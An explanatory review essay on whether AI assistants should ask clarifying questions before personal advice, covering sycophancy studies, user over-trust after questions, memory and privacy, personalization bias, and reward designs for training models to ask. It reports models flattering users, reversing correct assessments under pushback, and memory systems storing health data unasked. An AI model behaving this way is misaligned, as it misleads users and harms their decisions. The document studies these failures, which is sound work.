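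The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary for general readers suggests that developers add such a rewriting step to their standing instructions. It also warns that the tests used only single, artificial messages on subjects without a clear right answer. For the would-be trader, the step would turn "I'm convinced I should quit and trade" into "Should I quit and trade?" The rewritten question would have to keep the £18,000 and the monthly spending, or the advice would become generic again.

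### Real conversations and their effects

These experiments use artificial set-ups, so they can't show how often sycophancy occurs in practice. Anthropic used a Claude model to check for it in about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and the model classified 9% as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

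Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of conversations without pushback. Users often pushed back by criticising Claude's first assessment or by supplying "a flood of one-sided detail".

Anthropic then built artificial relationship conversations around these patterns and used them to train newer models. To test the models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two versions.

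One of its examples shows how context can help a model disagree. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

An assistant's agreement can affect people substantially. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's replies more highly, trusted it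 more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings therefore has a reason not to fix the problem.

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed what people did with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. They had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. So if a user says "I'm quitting on Friday" and the assistant responds with only a friendly clarifying question about what he plans to trade, he may reasonably think that it approves.

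### Would asking make this better or worse?

There is good reason to think that asking questions would make assistants more sycophantic. People who answer questions about a plan tend to explain why they like it, and they may add how they feel and who has let them down. Models agree more with users who share such details. The user may also trust the verdict more after answering several questions, even if the assistant learned nothing from the answers except what to flatter.

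But a question can also reveal a fact that undermines a flattering answer. The would-be trader may never have worked out how many months his savings would last, and once he has given his savings and monthly spending, it is harder for the assistant to encourage him to go ahead. In a dispute, the assistant can ask what the other person would say happened. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, so this question would at least bring that perspective into the conversation.

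Researchers have tested how models respond to users' profiles, past conversations, feelings and confident statements. They haven't tested whether an assistant that asks for a missing fact is more or less sycophantic than one that answers immediately, or whether asking for the other side of a story makes a model fairer.

The second experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 60 disputes, over things like overhanging trees and unpaid loans, with a full account from each side. In its test, researchers give a model both accounts and vary which one belongs to the user. They could instead hold back the other side's account until the assistant asks for it. In real life the user would have to supply that account, and might do so unfairly.

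### Wording questions to get facts

Leading questions, a familiar problem in surveys and courtrooms, suggest their own answers. An assistant that asks one could nudge the user toward an answer and then agree with it because the user stated it confidently. A neutral question makes it easier for the user to give an unwelcome answer.

| Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|
| "Are you excited to finally do this?" | "If trading earned nothing, how many months could you live on your savings?" |
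| "Your trades have gone well, haven't they?" | "What have your trades returned each year, including the losing years?" |
| "Is your partner being unsupportive?" | "What does your partner think of the plan, and why?" |
| "You're comfortable with risk, right?" | "What would you have to give up if you lost half of this money?" |

No experiment described here compares these two kinds of question, but the neutral ones fit the evidence better because a model can use the answers without agreeing with anybody. The same reasoning favours asking for facts before opinions. An assistant that already knows the user has nine months of savings can work out a provisional answer before it hears how much he wants to leave. It still has to ask about his goals, and "What would you want from a different job?" is a better question than "Why do you want to trade?", which invites him to argue for the plan. If he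 is distressed, the assistant can give its verdict gently without changing it.

Risk tolerance needs particular care because asking about it alone can lead an assistant to tell users what they want to hear. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), language models base investment recommendations mainly on how much risk users say they will accept, and give too little weight to age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents that carry out financial tasks. The agents mostly coped when a user disputed a correct answer, but most failed when given information about the user's preferences that contradicted that answer.

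An assistant should therefore check stated risk tolerance against capacity for loss, as European and British advisers must already do, and tell the user when the two conflict. *One Size Fits None* leaves open whether models would give better investment advice if they gathered information over several turns.

Assistants that store what they learn also need to be careful about what they keep. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems on conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view. The systems tended to save the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. On moral questions it could otherwise answer correctly, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view 6% of the time when it had the whole conversation, and 41% of the time when it had notes from a system called Mem0. With accurate notes, models often correctly answered questions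 they would otherwise have got wrong. For the trader, "had £18,000 in savings in March" is a useful note, but "has a talent for trading" is his own opinion, which the assistant may treat as a fact in a later conversation.

Training a model to resist users in general would be a poor solution. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a more credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%, so it resisted users more, but it resisted credible sources too. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less likely to learn from reliable sources.

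Those were multiple-choice questions, and personal advice may work differently. Still, an assistant that asks when a saver will need the money has to believe the answer. It should normally accept what users say about their savings, their debts and when their rent is due, because they usually know these things better than anyone, but it doesn't have the same reason to accept their views on whether shares will rise next year.

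## How do questions affect the person who is asked?

Answering questions takes effort and gives away personal information. It can also make people less careful with the advice that follows. In the best experiment on this, people who had answered two questions were happier with the assistant, spent less time checking its advice and accepted more of its mistakes.

### Checking the advice less

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included buying earbuds, renting a flat in Chicago and planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts. Each part had a firm requirement that stayed on the screen, such as having a smart lock installed within a week, and left a preference open, such as whether participants would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone else do it.

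Half the participants got a reply immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance to follow any preference a participant stated. Everyone saw one correct reply and two that each broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock might get a plan that used a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. In the question group, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

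| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% (not a significant difference) |

People in the question group accepted 60% of faulty replies when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. People who answered no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra mistakes the question group accepted were in parts the assistant had asked about. The question group also named the mistake less often in those parts (23% compared with 37%).

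Acceptance rose by about as much for correct replies as for faulty ones, so the questions seem to have made people readier to accept any reply without making them much worse at telling good from bad. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the people who were asked questions got replies based on their own preferences, while the other group got replies based on random ones. The harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the replies in the experiment were faulty. If only one in twenty were, nearly all the extra acceptances would be of good advice, but accepting a faulty reply could still lose somebody their savings.

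Zheng and colleagues explain the result through conversational grounding, the process by which people ask, answer and acknowledge until they think they have understood each other well enough to continue. Once users see their answer reflected in the reply, that part of the decision can feel settled. The question group felt that the assistant understood their needs better and felt less need to double-check, but their general trust in it was not significantly higher.

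The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation. The parts of the reply that the questions covered were also the parts that matched people's choices, so people may have skimmed them because they liked what they saw. A third group that stated the same preferences in its first message, without being asked, would help settle this. If that group accepted just as many mistakes, the questions themselves would not be the cause.

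The stakes were low, since nobody had to live in the flat or pay for the lock. The replies were about 200 words long, and none of the decisions needed expert knowledge. People might check more carefully if their own money or health depended on the advice. But they might also find the mistakes harder to see, because mistakes in medical or financial advice are often factual. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error.

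The FCA limits how much firms may find out for targeted support, partly because of a similar worry that clients who answer many questions will assume the advice takes everything into account. In this study, two questions were enough to make people check less. An assistant that has just asked a saver how she feels about risk should therefore take particular care to check that its recommendation also fits the date when she needs the money. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts they asked about and tell users which requirements they have checked.

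### Effort and bad questions

Few people in the experiment minded the questions, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But each decision involved only two questions with two answer choices each, and the researchers had screened the questions for relevance.

Pointless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, and used another model to rate how useful each question was likely to be. A question scored badly if, for example, the user had already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Two people then read pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which was more tiring. They chose the one with less useful questions 74% of the time, but the one with wordier questions only 57% of the time, little better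 than chance. Because they read the conversations rather than answering the questions themselves, this is indirect evidence of how real users would feel.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions the agents could ask. Without a limit, agents asked about 2.8 per task. Agents limited to one question kept 49% of the improvement that came from asking, those limited to two kept 71%, and those limited to three kept 80%. With one question, agents still kept 86% of their total score, but that figure understates the effect of the limit because agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score.

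Asking more questions did not reliably help more. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 on average and scored 31.9 points higher than when it asked none. A strict limit on questions would therefore hurt GPT-6-Astra's users more than GPT-4.1's.

Asking several questions at once also causes problems. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes how people used PITCH, an agent that starts conversations about their plans for the day. When PITCH put several questions in one message, people often spread their answers over several replies, and the answers no longer matched the last question. PITCH also stuck to its topic when people were busy with something else. A chatbot that waits for the user to write is less likely to ask at a bad time, but a user who is about to board a plane may still have no time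 for questions.

Some people quit before the questions end. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), 11 of 30 interviews with a dementia-screening chatbot ended early. Patients ended only two of these because of their length, both after more than an hour. Seven ended because the chatbot wrongly detected a request to stop.

People who have agreed to a medical interview will probably tolerate far more questions than someone typing a quick query at home. M R and colleagues had to assume how often their simulated users would give up, and chose a setting in which impatient users answered about two thirds of the questions. A developer could and should measure the real rate, because the value of a question depends heavily on how many people leave before getting any advice.

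### Disclosing personal information

People already tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a language model to check 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model identified personal health information, including everyday matters such as diet and sleep, in 21% of the conversations. It rated 3.6% as a high or extreme privacy risk because of details like stigmatised conditions, identifying information and precise locations.

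An assistant may also keep the answer to a single question after the conversation ends. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of them. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the users, although OpenAI's policy was not to remember sensitive facts unless asked. Zaman and Hoque also found that users had requested fewer than 5% of memories, and that ChatGPT sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting condition. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

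In the EU, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This requirement, known as data minimisation, fits with the value of information, because an assistant that asks a question whose answer couldn't change the recommendation is collecting data it doesn't need. But the data must also be adequate, so the principle doesn't favour advising people without knowing enough about them.

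Data minimisation also affects how an assistant should word a question. Answering "Will you need this money within five years?" reveals less than answering "What are you saving for?", and answering "Do you take a blood thinner?" reveals less than listing every medicine. But the full list might expose a danger the assistant hadn't thought of. An assistant can also use an answer once without storing it. That matters most for health data, which the GDPR puts in a special category with stricter rules.

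### Using personal details badly

Once an assistant has personal details, it may use them where they don't help. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without a user profile and found that profiles had three kinds of side effect.

- **Irrelevant personalization** means bringing up the user's age, job or mood in answer to a question that has nothing to do with them. On a scale where 100 means no such intrusions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100 to 27 when it had a profile, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only to 97. Profiles also lowered accuracy on tests of maths and general knowledge by up to 4.3 percentage points.
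- **Preference narrowing** means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. The researchers combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people, pooled the options that models suggested, and marked which would help each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one.
- **Sycophantic bias** means agreeing too readily with the user.

Advice is meant to narrow the options somewhat. A saver may well prefer three suitable options to twenty possible ones, so an answer that includes a smaller share of the useful options is not always worse. Narrowing does harm when the assistant drops an option based on a guess about what people like her want.

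Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91, but the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%. An assistant may therefore stop mentioning a user's divorce while the divorce still influences which options it offers. The models in these tests received profiles with ten attributes, whereas an assistant that asks for one necessary fact has much less information to misuse.

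### Different advice for different groups

In Wang and colleagues' test, models left out different useful options depending on the person's gender, age and physical health, and the researchers conclude that personalization reinforces social stereotypes. The people in that test were invented, but Choukhmane and colleagues found something similar with financial messages, where adding a label such as "I am a man" changed how much a model recommended putting into shares.

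Giving people different advice can be fair, because age affects how long money can stay invested and pregnancy affects which medicines are safe. It becomes a problem when the assistant uses a trait to guess a fact it could have asked about. A woman and a man who could both bear a 30% loss, and are otherwise in the same position, should get the same investment advice.

A model that doesn't ask about a user's gender or ethnicity may still infer them from the way the user writes, and rely on them in its advice. A developer can test for this by changing only the trait and checking whether the advice changes. Jargon can also make questions unfair. A question about "asset allocation" is easy for an experienced investor but may baffle someone who has never owned a share, which could widen the gap between the advice each receives.

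### People who want an answer and no interview

A competent adult may not want to be questioned. The saver who asks about an index fund may already have thought about when she will need the money, and may regard the rest as her own business. A librarian would hand her a book on investing without asking about her debts. An assistant that won't answer until she explains herself makes her disclose private information to get help, and assumes that she can't judge what is relevant.

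The usual reply is that she wants advice that is right for her and may not know which facts matter. This has some merit, and the judges in *Montgomery* made much the same point about patients. But *Montgomery* is mainly about telling people of risks, which an assistant can often do without asking them questions. If it says that the fund is a bad place for money she will need within five years, she can make an informed choice without disclosing anything.

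Many people like being asked questions, but that doesn't settle when an assistant should ask them. In Sayres and colleagues' first round of interviews, everyone who preferred questions before an answer wanted to understand a symptom. The second round covered a wider range of health questions, and three people preferred the ordinary version of the model, mostly because they felt their own questions didn't need narrowing down.

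The objection is weaker when someone else bears the risk, as when a father asks what dose of a medicine to give his child. It is also weaker when the assistant itself is about to move the money, or when the user seems too distressed or confused to judge.

There are several ways to find out more, or to manage without the missing fact, while leaving the user in control.

| Approach | What the user must do before getting advice | Main weakness |
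|---|---|---|
| Optional question with an answer | Nothing | The user may overlook the question and act on the answer |
| Stated assumption | Nothing | The user has to notice if it is wrong |
| Conditional answer | Nothing, but must then choose the right case | Some cases are hard to judge, and a long list is tiring |
| One question at a time | Answer at least one question | Several questions mean several delays |

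The first three respect a user's wish not to answer, even if she doesn't state it. Asking one question at a time is easier on her than a questionnaire, but it respects that wish only if she can skip a question and still get help. Even people who like questions want to see an answer. In Sayres and colleagues' third round, some participants preferred the questions and the answer in separate columns, but everyone preferred a visible answer to one they had to click to open.

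Stating an assumption might also reduce the problem Zheng and colleagues found, because it gives the user something specific to check. In their experiment, they put the questions before the reply and didn't compare other approaches.

### Using memory instead of asking

An assistant that remembers what a user has said can avoid asking again. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system for ChatGPT in 2026, promises that users won't have to reintroduce themselves in each chat. Memory can also help an assistant choose better questions. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers in the same task, the burden on users fell by a further 13%, with little loss in performance.

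However, people's circumstances change. OpenAI acknowledges that its older saved memories tended to become outdated, and says the new system updates them over time, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip the user took in July. Such updates are fairly easy when the memory has a date, but harder when a fact stops being true because of another event the user mentions. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and, months later, says they have broken a leg. An assistant planning their commute should realise that they can't cycle.

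Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a suitable response 55% of the time. In the simpler scenarios, it recognised an outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the user's request was based on that fact. Newer models may do better, and the researchers' own prototype reached 68% overall.

According to *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), outdated facts are especially hard to catch in open-ended advice because a reply can depend on a fact without mentioning it. For example, an assistant might recommend investing because it assumes the user still has a job they lost in June, and the user would see no sign of that assumption in the reply.

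An assistant's memories can also surprise people. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) asked 20 people about ChatGPT's memory in software development. Participants generally found the memories accurate, but several noticed some that were outdated or came from one-off conversations, and people disliked it when irrelevant personal information carried over. Five did not know that information could pass between conversations. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant complained that the companion still considered them "very guarded" even when they spoke openly. The researchers suggest that whether a companion should ask permission before using a memory depends on how sensitive the memory is and what the user has agreed to.

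ChatGPT users can now see which stored information shaped an answer, and edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This helps only users who look, so when the advice is consequential, an assistant can show the user the remembered fact and ask about it: "In March you had £18,000 in savings and no debts. Is that still right?" Confirming a fact takes less effort than supplying it again, and the user finds out what the assistant has kept. Facts that can change, such as a job, a debt or a list of medicines, need this check whenever the advice depends on them, but a date of birth never does.

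## How can a model be trained to ask the right questions?

Chatbot training usually rewards answering and does little to reward asking. In preference training, raters compare several replies to the same message, and the developer trains the model to write replies like the ones the raters preferred. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the saver's message about the $20,000. One recommends a broad index fund, and the other asks when the saver will need the money. The recommendation looks complete, but the question helps only once the saver has answered it and the model has used the answer, and the rater doesn't see either step.

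*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is why models tend to assume one meaning when they answer an ambiguous request. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) adds that raters have to guess what somebody else wanted, and may like longer replies than the user would.

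Both teams offer this as a conjecture, but some evidence supports it. Zhang and his co-authors used a scoring model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to pick the best clarifying questions for training. This helped one of the three models they trained and made little difference to the other two. Scoring the same questions by what happened after the user replied helped all three.

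### Early methods

A model can ask useful questions without special training if it is told to ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, a method in which GPT-4 interviews a person and then predicts their choices. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than a paragraph participants wrote about their own preferences, and participants said that answering took less effort than writing. But GPT-4 never had to decide whether to ask, because it was told to.

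In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on its own best questions. They gave GPT-4 a user's full profile and had it write an ideal answer to a request, such as help finding a job. They gave the small model only the request. It held ten short conversations with a simulated user with that profile, and the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained the model on the conversations they kept, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

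A model trained only to ask questions can lose the ability to answer them. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by adding the model's own final answers to the training conversations. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model started making things up, probably because those answers relied on personal details that its questions had not uncovered.

Herlihy and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Microsoft, changed the model's instructions without changing the model itself. They use the term "conversational prior" for a chatbot's default tendency to refuse, answer directly, hedge with a long answer covering many cases, ask up to three questions, or interrogate the user with more than three. Their classifier labeled over 23% of 600 real requests as missing critical information, yet GPT-4 mostly answered directly or hedged. They tried a fixed instruction to ask clarifying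 questions when appropriate, and a system that learned from past conversations which instruction to add at each point. In tests with simulated users, both methods made recommendations more useful when requests were vague and made little difference when requests were complete.

Zhang and his co-authors changed the training signal. They used factual questions to which different people expected different answers. For each clarifying question the model proposed, simulated users replied according to the answer they had in mind, and the model then answered each of them. The researchers scored each clarifying question by the share of users who then got the answer they expected. They scored direct answers the same way and favored them in ties, so the model had no reason to ask when asking didn't help.

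With Llama 3 as the base model, this method raised the answer score from 24.8 to 36.5 out of 100 for a version that always asked a question. A version that could choose whether to ask scored 29.1. In a test with Llama 2, the model's choices about when to ask were little better than random, matching human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

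Asking for clarification also improved answers to questions with only one meaning, which is odd if its purpose is to resolve ambiguity. The simulated users knew the right answer, and their replies may have hinted at it, even though the researchers removed replies that stated it.

### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea from factual questions to longer tasks such as writing and coding. Their method scores a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to:

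1. The model sees a conversation so far and writes a possible reply. It doesn't see the user's full goal.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It knows the goal, copies the user's style and continues the conversation with the model for a few turns.
3. The system repeats this several times, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
4. It scores each whole conversation and averages the scores. That average is the reward for the original reply.
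5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is

task success − penalty for length + engagement

Task success might mean that the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately and wrongly assumes that the user wants common words removed. Another asks about the user's preferences. A model that scored only the immediate reply rated the code higher. When the scoring looked two or three turns ahead, the question rated higher because it led to code that worked.

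Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. They report that it did 18.5% better on average than the best alternative, the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest, with maths accuracy rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of working code from 11% to 13%. The model also learned to ask too often. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

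Unlike most researchers who train models to ask questions, Wu and colleagues ran a sizeable test with people, in which 201 participants wrote a document with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the version that was only instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, so the study couldn't show how many people would have left when the questions started.

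### Rewarding questions about missing facts

CollabLLM rewards the conversation as a whole, so the model gets little indication of which question helped. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward each question according to whether it asks for something the user left out. They do this with AskBench, which is both a test and the pattern for their training data.

A language model takes an exam question with a known answer, removes or blurs some details, and lists what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The assistant sees only the shortened question, and the missing details become hidden checkpoints.

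A second model acts as both judge and simulated user. If the assistant asks a question, the judge reveals only what the assistant asked for, so a vague "can you tell me more?" gets much less information than "does he have diabetes?" The assistant normally has three turns and must answer by the last one. AskBench has 400 conversations of this kind, drawn from medicine, maths, science and general reasoning. Another 400 keep all the details but add a confident false claim that the assistant has to correct.

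Zhao and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well. The reward uses a few fixed scores.

| When | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
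| | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The model improved a great deal on questions with missing details.

| | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked a needless question after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen after training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
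| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |

Better questions probably explain only part of the rise in correct answers. The trained model's score on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%, so it must have learned something besides asking. When details were missing, it obtained more of them than before training, which is more direct evidence that its questions improved.

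Gemini's results point to a weakness in the method, which rewards the model for asking about missing details even when they aren't essential. Gemini answered correctly more than half the time but rarely obtained all the missing details, which means many of them can't have been essential.

Every training question also has something wrong with it, so answering immediately is never right under the reward. The effect shows up on a different test, which mixes vague and clear tasks. The trained model asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks without asking anything, down from 100%. Training on false claims made this worse, and that version asked a needless question in 46% of the conversations that contained a false claim.

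### Separating when to ask from what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, include clear requests in training and penalise the model for asking for clarification on them. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One depends on whether the model asks and whether people have labelled the request as ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
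|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Compared with not asking, asking raises the model's reward by 0.6 when a request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 when the request is clear. The design is "asymmetric" in that missing a needed question lowers the reward twice as much as asking a needless one.

This bonus says nothing about the quality of the question, so the model could collect it by asking anything. The other reward, called counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

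gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

P is the probability that a separate copy of the model assigns to the right answer. If P is 20% without the user's reply and 60% with it, the gain is log 0.6 − log 0.2, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. If the user's reply only repeats the original request, P hardly changes and the reward is close to zero.

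Unlike ordinary information gain, this measure counts only movement towards the right answer, but it ignores the stakes in the same way.

The copy of the model that supplies the probabilities stays fixed throughout training. When Li and colleagues instead had the model being trained score its own questions, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests.

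The main test of CIGAsk used PACIFIC, a set of questions about tables in company reports. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only instructed to ask replied "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. Removing one reward at a time shows what each contributes. The answer score here measures how closely the model's wording matches the right answer, from 0 to 1.

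| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

About 60% of the model's questions on PACIFIC would be unnecessary, because it asks for clarification on 26% of clear requests and only about 16% of all requests are ambiguous. In 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. It asked less often on general knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, requesting clarification for about 6% to 9% of them.

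### A reward that pays only when the missing fact matters

Neither method fits the saver's question exactly. "Should I put my savings into an index fund?" is clear, so training on ambiguity labels might wrongly discourage the model from asking, while a checklist might reward it for asking about facts that don't matter. A simpler design scores the model 1 if its final recommendation suits the user's hidden profile and 0 if it doesn't, subtracting 0.1 for each question.

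Suppose a model scores 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If 30% of simulated savers need their money soon and the model recommends a share fund to every saver, it scores 0.7 on average. If it first asks when they need the money, it can advise everyone correctly and scores 0.9. Now suppose the same savers are choosing between two easy-access savings accounts that differ only in their interest rates. The account with the higher rate is right for everybody, so the model scores 1.0 by answering without asking and 0.9 if it asks. It gradually learns to ask about timing in the first case but not the second.

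| Request | Average reward for answering at once | Average reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Share fund or savings account? | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Which of two savings accounts? | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Fund that is a scam for 1% of users, with a mistake scored 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Same fund, with that mistake scored −20 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

A bonus of 0.3 for every question would spoil this, since asking would then earn 1.2 in every row. The last two rows show why the reward has to reflect how bad a mistake is. If losing everything to a scam counts the same as an ordinary mistake, the model learns not to ask about scams.

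The design could also fail because of how the training method scales rewards. AskBench and CIGAsk both use a method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same request and divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group. If every attempt in a group faces the same hidden saver, then for the 70% of savers who don't need their money soon, the attempts' rewards differ only by the 0.1 penalty for asking. Dividing by the spread makes that penalty count as much as a wrong recommendation does for the other 30%. Because the penalty comes up more often, the model would learn not to ask. The attempts in each group should therefore face different savers who send the same message.

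This design requires someone to decide which recommendation suits each profile, which is easy for a question about a table. For personal advice, a developer would need professionals to write or check the profiles and the right answers, and the professionals would sometimes disagree.

### Using the reply

Asking a good question helps only if the model can use the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two models on example conversations from the PACIFIC dataset. The models almost never asked about ambiguous requests before training, but asked about roughly 70% of them afterwards. When they were right to ask, however, the Llama model's final answer was correct only 28% of the time, and the Qwen model's only 18%.

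Su and Healey conclude that interpreting the user's reply is now the main difficulty. But their figures don't fully separate misinterpreting a reply from asking the wrong question, because a model got credit for asking any question. If it asked about the wrong detail, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", which gave the model nothing to interpret.

The problem also seems to depend on the training. CIGAsk used a similar Qwen model on the same dataset and scored 0.768 on the requests where it had asked. The two studies measure correctness differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that rewarding the final answer as well as the question helps. Copying good conversations teaches a model when people ask questions, but not necessarily how to use a reply such as "as of December 31, 2019".

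Personal advice may be harder in this respect. An assistant that asks which year a user means can then look up the figure for that year. But when a saver answers that she might need "some of it, maybe, if my mother moves in", the assistant still has to work out how much she should keep in cash.

### Training for medical conversations

The results so far come from factual questions, exam questions, writing and coding. The research described here has trained models to seek missing facts in only one area of consequential advice, which is medicine. Nobody has yet shown that these methods improve advice about money or legal problems. PACIFIC deals with finance, but it only tests whether a model can find the right figure.

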